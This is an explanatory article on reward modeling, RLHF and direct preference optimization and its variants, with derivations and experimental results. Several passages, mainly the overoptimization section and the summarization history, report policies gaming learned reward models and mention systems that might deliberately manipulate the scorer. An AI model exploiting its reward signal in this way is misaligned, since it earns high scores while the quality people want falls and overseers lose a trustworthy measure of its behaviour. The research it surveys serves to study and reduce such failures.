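# Direct preference optimization, verifiable rewards and the place of learned reward models

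## What was reward modeling meant to do, and how did it work?

Reward modeling is a method for giving an AI system a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare pairs of the system's attempts and say which is better. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the system is then trained until its attempts score highly with the reward model. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern form in 2017 and 2018 on video games and simulated robots. OpenAI then applied it to language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

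Since 2023, two other families of methods have taken over much of what reward models did. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate network to score answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer. How much of the original reward modeling programme survives depends on what its proponents claimed for it.

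### Goals that people can recognize but not write down

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing what to do) to get more reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. A summary of a Reddit post has no score, and the obvious substitutes work poorly. One is ROUGE, a standard formula that measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a human-written summary. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that ROUGE agreed with human judges about 57% of the time on summaries from models that had only learned to imitate. On summaries from the better models the team went on to train, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

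People can often choose between two attempts without being able to state the rule they are using. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training method on that ability. Their design runs three processes side by side:

- The policy acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
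- Software picks pairs of clips from the resulting behavior, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person, who marks one as better, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
- Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the comparisons gathered so far.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" asked people to compare behaviors because they gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. It used the comparisons to train a reward model, which then scored the policy's behavior, because a policy may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone can watch. In the paper's experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions.

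On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. Some policies matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning, but the one playing Qbert never cleared the first level. These experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The most telling result was that the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright with 900 comparisons, in under an hour. That task had no reward function to compare with.

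The team had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training, though. When it collected them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. On Pong, one policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played the same rally endlessly.

### From a technique to a research direction

A year later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed this technique as a general way to build systems that act as their users intend. The system learns what to achieve from the user's feedback, then learns how to achieve it by reinforcement learning. This approach assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks worth solving, judging an outcome is easier than producing the behavior that leads to it. They made an exception to the second assumption for tasks with very few possible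 outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions, where a bare "yes" gives the judge no information to help assess it. They argued that asking for an explanation along with the answer makes judging easier again, since checking an explanation is usually easier than finding one.

Some outcomes are too long or too technical for a person to judge unaided. For these, "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" proposed recursive reward modeling, in which systems trained on simpler tasks help the user evaluate the next system. For example, reading every draft of a fantasy novel would take too long, but an assistant could summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, and people could train that assistant by reward modeling too. The paper left open whether small errors accumulate from one level to the next. It also set aside the question of whose preferences a system should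 serve, and stated that the direction might fail.

### The move to language models

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried the method on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Training it to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful style took only 5,000 comparisons, in which labelers chose the best of four continuations. People preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. The summarization models, trained with 60,000 comparisons, copied whole sentences from the source, and labelers preferred their summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. The researchers did not consider this a triumph, because copying is an easy way to be accurate and labelers can check for it quickly, so the models had probably learned to copy because labelers relied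 on that check.

Stiennon and colleagues improved the data by collecting comparisons in large batches, training the labelers and continuing to check their judgments. Labelers came to agree with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), trained with this feedback, wrote summaries that people preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%.

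In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) widened the task from summaries to almost anything a customer might type, and trained InstructGPT to do it. Labelers preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but lacked this training. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion parameters, they preferred its answers 85% of the time.

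### The three stages and their two formulas

The three-stage training that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT became the standard pipeline. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. Second, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a 6-billion-parameter reward model learned from these rankings to score an answer to a given prompt with a single number. Third, the model wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored them without any human labeling. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then made high-scoring answers more likely, in steps small enough to keep training stable.

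A language model is a policy in the sense used above: given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer.

The reward model's training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score and that the chance of one answer winning a comparison depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

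Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that the labeler preferred, $y_l$ the one that lost, and $r(x,y)$ the reward model's score for answer $y$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Chess ratings work the same way: the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of the game. Training then adjusts the reward model to make this loss as small as possible:

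$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the dataset of human comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it. Suppose the reward model gives two answers scores of 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer is 73%. If the labeler preferred the first, this pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the labeler preferred the second, it adds 1.31, and training narrows the gap between the scores and may reverse it.

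Adding 10 to both scores leaves the difference at 1, so the prediction is still 73% and the loss is the same. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, and a score of 11.5 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, so they shifted the scores to make the labelers' demonstrations average 0.

The third stage has its own formula. The policy should earn high scores without straying too far from where it began:

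$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{X},\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \,\right]$$

$\mathcal{X}$ is the set of prompts, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy in training, $\pi$, gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from it. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference to give some answer, the logarithm of that ratio is 2.3, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the answer's score falls by 0.23. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the whole term is called the KL penalty.

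According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Without the penalty, a policy that Ziegler and colleagues rewarded for cheerfulness alone produced strings of happy-sounding words with no grammar. They also wrote down the exact solution to the penalized problem, a policy that multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute this directly for a real language model because it would require scoring every possible answer, and PPO only approaches it by trial and error. DPO later started from the same objective.

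### Overoptimization

Researchers included the penalty because they expected the reward model to be wrong somewhere. Leike and colleagues reproduced an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a fresh agent against it. The predicted reward kept climbing while the real game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues called the gaming of a learned reward possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar pattern when people judged summaries. Light training against the reward model improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, and eventually the model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences. In this failure, called overoptimization, the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls.

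Human labels were too expensive for mapping the effect in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labelers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

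The gold score rose and then fell in both cases. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, these curves fitted:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

$R$ is the gold score, set to zero at the start, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted numbers that differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ gives the early gain and $b$ the later damage. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it still fit when they later extended the experiment to $n$ = 60,000.

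There seem to be two different failures. A reward model's scores are partly noise, so picking the highest-scoring answers means picking some that were overrated by chance, and the true gain is smaller than the predicted one. In the simple cases that Gao and colleagues analyzed, this kind of noise never turns a gain into a loss. They attributed the downturn to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

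A better reward model helped. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, and more data helped too, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still lists this as an open gap in their work. A larger policy gained less from the training but peaked at almost the same distance. More surprisingly, the KL penalty did not improve the trade-off between distance and gold score. It acted like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

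Fresh labels should also help, which fits the 2017 Pong result. Splitting the distance $d$ into $k$ equal parts and retraining the reward model before each one would add $b\,d \log k$ to the reinforcement learning formula. This is calculated from the fitted curve, assuming $a$ and $b$ stay the same from part to part, and the researchers did not test it.

These results come from language models of the GPT-3 generation, with another network standing in for the human. The set-up measures how far a proxy departs from its labels, but it can't detect when the labels themselves depart from what people want, which was the problem with the copied summaries in 2019. Gao and colleagues also thought their curves might break down for systems that can deliberately manipulate the scorer. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement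 learning curve also fits methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model to overoptimize.

### Five claims

The term "reward modeling" covers several ideas that happened to be introduced together. A later method can drop one and keep the rest.

1. Human judgments supply the objective where nobody can write one. The backflip is the cleanest case. Whose judgments they are is another matter: Ouyang and colleagues said that InstructGPT follows the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers (about 40 contractors) and themselves.

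2. A learned function extends those judgments to new answers. Without this, the third stage of the pipeline would need a person to read every answer. The extension is imperfect but real. Reward models of the InstructGPT type predicted the choices of the labelers who had trained them 72% of the time and those of other labelers 70% of the time, when two labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

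3. The policy is optimized on its own outputs against that function. It can therefore find answers better than any a labeler wrote. By the same route it can wander to places where the function is wrong, and the downturn in Gao and colleagues' curves is the cost.

4. Judging is easier than doing. This is the second assumption of Leike and colleagues, and it is what would let people train systems to do things they cannot do themselves. The copied summaries are a caution here, since judging can be easy because the judge is checking the wrong thing.

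5. An objective held apart from the policy can be inspected and corrected. Leike and colleagues argued that someone who understands the reward function knows what the system is optimizing for, and can test it separately from the system's behavior. Stiennon and colleagues did a small version of this. They gave a reward model of 6.7 billion parameters pairs in which a person had improved a summary by shortening it. It scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, against 76% for human judges, and so they had found a bias towards length by examining the reward model directly.

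## How does direct preference optimization train without a separate reward model?

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective, which gives the best policy for any reward function. Ziegler and colleagues had already written down this solution, but nobody could compute it. The paper rearranges it to give the reward function for which a given policy is best. Adjusting the policy therefore also adjusts that reward, so human comparisons can train the policy directly, with the kind of loss that RLHF uses for its reward model.

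### From reward to policy and back

For a given reward function $r$, the policy that earns the most after the KL penalty is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The number $Z(x)$, known as the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any policy $\pi$, the penalized reward on a prompt can be rearranged as $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_r$. Only the divergence depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so $\pi = \pi_r$ maximizes the penalized reward.

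Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards of 1 and 0, and let $\beta$ be 1. The best policy gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Dividing each by its reference probability and taking the logarithm gives log-ratios of 0.38 and −0.62, and $\log Z$ is 0.62. Adding $\log Z$ to each log-ratio gives the original rewards, 1 and 0.

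For a real language model $Z(x)$ is still out of reach. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. When one reward is subtracted from the other, the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. In the small example, 0.38 minus −0.62 is 1, the same difference as before. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the labelers' true reward, the chance that they prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

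$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l\mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Nobody knows $\pi^*$, so DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi$, in its place and looks for the version of it that makes the recorded choices most probable:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

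This is the reward model's loss from the RLHF pipeline, with $\hat r$ in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call $\hat r$ the implicit reward and subtitled their paper "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Computing the loss requires the log-probabilities of two finished answers under both the policy and the frozen reference model. The same cancellation works for rankings of several answers under the Plackett–Luce model, which generalizes Bradley–Terry.

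### What one training step does

Training moves the policy against the gradient of this loss:

$$\nabla \text{loss}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second bracket raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability of the wrong choice under the current implicit reward. Pairs that the policy orders wrongly therefore have much more influence than pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin.

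This example uses a $\beta$ of 0.1, a common setting. If one answer in a pair has a log-ratio of +2 and the other has −1, the policy gives the first about 7.4 times its probability under the reference model and the second about 0.37 times.

| Log-ratio, preferred answer | Log-ratio, other answer | Margin | Modeled preference | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
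| +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 57% | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| −1 | +2 | −0.3 | 43% | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| +12 | −10 | 2.2 | 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The last row shows how $\beta$ still limits how far the policy moves from the reference, although the loss has no separate penalty term. With $\beta = 0.1$, the two log-ratios must differ by 22 to reach a modeled preference of 90%. If $\beta$ were 1, a difference of 2.2 would be enough, and the weight would shrink while the policy was still close to the reference. A difference of 22 is small per token, because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over all its tokens (words or pieces of words). Over 200 tokens, it averages 0.11 each.

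Rafailov and colleagues found that the weight matters. They tried unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one without the weight. Given Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over. A log-probability can fall without limit, so unless something stops it, training keeps making the rejected answer less likely and ruins the model.

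The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. A log-ratio of −1 for the preferred answer and −4 for the rejected one gives the same loss as +2 and −1, so the loss can fall even as the preferred answer becomes less likely. Later researchers studied this side effect closely.

### Which rewards a policy can represent

Rafailov and colleagues show that writing the reward as a log-ratio loses nothing that comparisons could have revealed. They treat two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same Bradley–Terry preferences and have the same best policy under the KL penalty.

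Theorem 1 of the DPO paper assumes that the reference policy gives every answer to every prompt a probability above zero and that $\beta$ is positive. Under these conditions, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$. The proof takes any reward in the class and subtracts $\beta \log Z(x)$, which turns the rewards of 1 and 0 in the small example into 0.38 and −0.62. Each class contains exactly one such reward, because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1. This fixes the zero point that Ouyang and colleagues had to choose by hand.

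Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, found that DPO matches RLHF under somewhat broader conditions than this derivation suggests. Even if people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the two methods have the same best policy, and so make the same mistake, provided that the best-fitting scores are finite.

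These results describe ideal solutions. "Some policy" means some assignment of probabilities to all possible answers. A given network may be unable to produce that assignment, and training on a finite dataset may not find it.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

The first was a controlled test in which GPT-2-large continued film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the labels, so its score could serve as the true reward. The team sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and formed six labeled pairs from each set. They ran 22 training runs with different methods and settings, measuring the true reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even beat a version of PPO trained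 directly on the classifier's scores, which avoided reward model errors. DPO and PPO have the same optimum here, so the gap measures how far PPO fell short of it, at least as this team tuned it.

The summarization experiment used the Reddit posts and human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues. DPO and PPO both started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model picks words). At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the base model, while DPO's dropped much less. The researchers had barely tuned $\beta$, so they thought DPO might do even better.

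People also compared the two directly and preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. This is a useful check on GPT-4's judgments, which depended on the prompt. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries in 47% of these comparisons when asked only which summary covered the important points, and in 54% when the prompt also asked for concision. The main results use the second prompt because it came closer to human judgment. With that prompt, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another (67% and 65%). Still, changing the prompt shifted the result by seven points, so the four-point gap between 61% and 57% is weak evidence by itself.

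The team then tested both summarization models on news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, although the models had trained only on Reddit posts. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's did so 26% of the time. This was an early sign that a policy trained on a fixed set of pairs could work on new material, even without the extra unlabeled Reddit prompts that PPO used in training.

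The dialogue experiment has the weakest comparison because it contains no competent PPO run. It used a public collection of 170,000 conversations from the AI company Anthropic and Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The team's only PPO model had been trained by someone else, and they found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model. As a rough stand-in for PPO, they used best-of-$n$ sampling, with $n = 128$ and a learned reward model as the scorer. DPO did about as well or better, with a small fraction of the computation per answer.

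### What DPO takes out of the pipeline

Most of DPO's appeal was practical. It needs no reward model, no fresh answers from the policy during training, and no value function (an estimator of expected reward that PPO usually trains to steady its updates). It uses only the policy and the frozen reference model, and its loss function takes about a dozen lines of code. This let anyone who could fine-tune a model on example answers train one on preferences too.

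The drawback of DPO is that the policy no longer learns from its own latest attempts. In Rafailov and colleagues' recipe, the reference policy writes the pairs, people label them, and the dataset then stays fixed. If the pairs come from a different model, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning on the preferred answers, so that the reference policy is closer to the source of the data. Christiano and colleagues had found in 2017 that a reward model could learn only part of the goal if all comparisons were gathered at the start. DPO can use new pairs gathered as the policy changes, but this brings back the sampling that DPO had removed. The loss also doesn't depend on who labeled the pairs. In the sentiment experiment the labels came from a classifier, and many later recipes use a learned model.

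### IPO: a limit on certainty

Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind warned that DPO's KL penalty can fail when preferences are nearly certain. If everyone prefers answer A to answer B, the Bradley–Terry model can represent this only with an infinite gap between their scores. In DPO, an infinite gap drives the probability of B to zero whatever the value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty has no effect. Few real preferences are that certain, but they often look that way in datasets. If 80% of people would choose A but only one or two people labeled the pair, the data may well show A winning every time.

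RLHF can have the same problem in theory. Azar and colleagues suggest that the problem is milder in practice because regularization keeps the reward model from fitting such data fully, so its scores stay finite. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

They traced the trouble to a quantity that both methods maximize when the Bradley–Terry model holds: the average log-odds of winning. Raising the chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. Identity preference optimization (IPO) maximizes the chance of winning itself, so a percentage point counts the same everywhere. The result is a squared loss. With $h$ for the difference between the two log-ratios, it is, up to a constant factor,

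$$\text{loss}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, IPO's target difference is 5. The pair with log-ratios of +2 and −1 has a difference of 3, so IPO raises it toward 5. If the difference were 6, IPO would lower it. DPO would keep pushing the difference up for as long as training lasted, but with less and less force.

In the simplest case, there are two answers, one is always preferred, and the reference policy gives them equal probability. The best IPO policy then chooses the preferred answer 99% of the time at $\beta$ = 0.1, 62% at $\beta$ = 1 and 51% at $\beta$ = 10, while DPO ends up choosing it 100% of the time at all three values. Azar and colleagues found the same contrast in small simulations with three possible answers. They left tests on language models to future work, so their case for IPO rests on the mathematics and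 these toy problems.

### KTO: good or bad instead of better or worse

Pairs are expensive to collect. Users of a product more often leave a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down on a single answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for that kind of data. The initials stand for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. With $\rho$ for the log-ratio of an answer, its value is

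$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\rho - z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \rho)\big) & \text{if it is bad} \end{cases}$$

Training maximizes the average value. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad examples count, which helps when one kind is scarce. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. In practice, KTO estimates it roughly by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch. If the policy raises the log-ratio of a good answer by shifting its probabilities in a blunt way, $z_0$ also rises and cancels the gain.

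KTO also treats difficult examples differently from DPO. In DPO, the gradient weight approaches 1 for the pairs that the policy orders most wrongly, some of which are mislabeled. In KTO, the update fades to zero when the log-ratio is extreme in either direction. This reduces the effect of bad labels, but it may also prevent the policy from learning from hard examples that are correctly labeled.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on models from about 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. They split each preference pair into one good and one bad example, and found that KTO matched or beat DPO. On a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.0% before preference training, 40.0% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. DPO and KTO scored almost the same on a broad test of knowledge. Because these examples came from pairs, the team also trained on another dataset using only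 one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model's answers beat the dataset's own 63% of the time, against 60% for DPO on full pairs. The margins of error overlap, but matching DPO with so much less data is still impressive.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also ran a simplified PPO on the fixed dataset, with a reward of +1 for every preferred answer and −1 for every rejected one. It matched DPO at every model size except 30 billion parameters. At these scales, the form of the loss seems to matter at least as much as a finely graded reward. They recommend KTO for labels on single answers and for noisy or contradictory comparisons, but expect DPO to do better on clean, consistent pairs. They also concede that a value function for gambling with money is almost certainly wrong for judging text.

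### ORPO and SimPO: no reference policy

DPO, IPO and KTO all compare the policy with a frozen copy, which takes up memory and computation. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) dropped the copy and merged preference training into supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to imitate the preferred answer, while a small added term, based on the ratio of the odds of the two answers, penalizes the style of the rejected one. They reasoned that imitation accounts for most of the learning and a minor penalty is enough to steer it. In tests by Ethayarajh and colleagues, ORPO scored 36.5% on the mathematics problems, below the model's starting score, though it did better than DPO on a set of hard reasoning tasks. These figures come from one dataset and from the designers of a rival method.

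Meng and colleagues proposed SimPO, short for simple preference optimization, in 2024. As *SLIME* (2026) describes it, SimPO replaces the implicit reward with the policy's own log-probability for the answer, divided by the answer's length, and requires the preferred answer to lead by a set margin $\gamma$:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

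Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Each additional token lowers the answer's total log-probability, so comparing raw totals would confuse quality with length. DPO's reference policy partly offsets this, since a long answer is improbable under both the trained model and the reference. Without the reference policy, dividing by $|y|$ is needed to correct for length.

Neither method solves the KL-penalized problem that DPO started from. Their losses have no reference policy to measure distance from, so Theorem 1 does not apply.

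| Method | What it changes in the loss | Needs pairs? | Needs a reference policy? | Assumes Bradley–Terry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Puts log-ratios in place of reward scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IPO | Aims at a fixed gap between log-ratios | Yes | Yes | No |
| KTO | Values each answer against a reference point | No, good/bad labels | Yes, though a weaker version omits it | No |
| ORPO | Adds an odds-ratio penalty to imitation | Yes | No | Not as a starting point |
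| SimPO | Uses average log-probability per token and a margin | Yes | No | Yes, with a margin |

### Where the equivalence breaks down

The "some policy" in Theorem 1 may not be one a network can produce. A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it can represent only some implicit rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO then fits the closest reward the network can represent, where closeness depends on how often each pair appears in the data. The resulting policy can reverse people's preferences or earn less reward on average than the starting model, even with unlimited data and labelers who follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. The analysis relies on an approximation that holds when $\beta$ is large.

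Suppose three answers have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives them equal probability. The policy being trained has a single parameter. Before normalization, raising it increases the log-probability of the second answer twice as much as that of the first and leaves the third unchanged. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, DPO raises the parameter because both better answers should rank above the worst, and the second-best answer becomes the most likely. If the data contain only comparisons between the top two, DPO lowers the parameter because that is the only way to rank the first above the second, and the worst answer becomes the most likely.

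With the correct rewards for all three answers, reinforcement learning could not get this policy to rank them properly either. But it would never turn the dial down, because that would lower the average reward. Reinforcement learning works from the answers the policy would give, while DPO works from the pairs in the dataset. This advantage depends on a reward model that has learned the third answer's score from somewhere. To fix DPO itself, the 2025 paper proposes AuxDPO, which adds adjustable quantities to the implicit reward during training so that it can fit the comparisons better.

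A larger network should narrow this gap, but it can't help if no set of scores fits what people prefer. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates the two problems and gives a test for the second that compares three answers at a time. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry model, each result corresponds to a score difference of 1, so A should lead C by 2 and win 88% of their comparisons. If A wins only 60%, no Bradley–Terry model can fit all three results. An explicit reward model trained with the same loss has the same limitation, so this is no reason to prefer RLHF to DPO.

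The remaining weakness is coverage, because a loss computed on pairs constrains the answers in those pairs and leaves the rest largely free. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves this for IPO, the method designed to stay near the reference policy. If the data compare only two of three possible answers, the loss fixes the ratio of their probabilities, but any share of the total probability can move to the third. The policy's KL divergence from the reference then has no upper limit. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) notes that DPO's guarantees likewise require data broad enough to cover whatever any policy might write. Its remedy is to train several lightweight DPO-style policies, each on a separate part of the data.

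## Does direct preference optimization do as well as training against a reward model?

On a fixed set of preference pairs, DPO usually does a little worse than well-tuned training against a reward model. Most of the gap closes if DPO trains on answers that the policy has just written. The better answer in each new pair must then be identified, and outside mathematics and code this is usually done with a learned reward model, which DPO was designed to remove.

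### PPO with better tuning

In the original experiments, DPO matched or beat PPO, but PPO is hard to set up, and Rafailov and colleagues had no competent PPO run for dialogue. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that PPO's results depend heavily on its set-up, so beating an untuned PPO proves very little. They trained a 34-billion-parameter code model on APPS, a collection of programming problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts passed its tests. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems. After PPO with small batches, it solved 18.0%. It solved 44.4% after PPO with larger batches, rescaled estimates of how much better an answer did than expected, and a reference policy that slowly followed the trained one.

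With these settings, PPO beat plain DPO on every task Xu and colleagues tried. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with Meta's open model Llama 2 7B, PPO's answer won 42% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4, DPO's won 30%, and the rest were ties. Xu and colleagues also ran DPO in rounds. In each round, the latest policy generated new answers, a learned reward model labeled them, and the policy became the reference for the next round. This narrowed the gap on the dialogue data to 36% for PPO against 28% for DPO.

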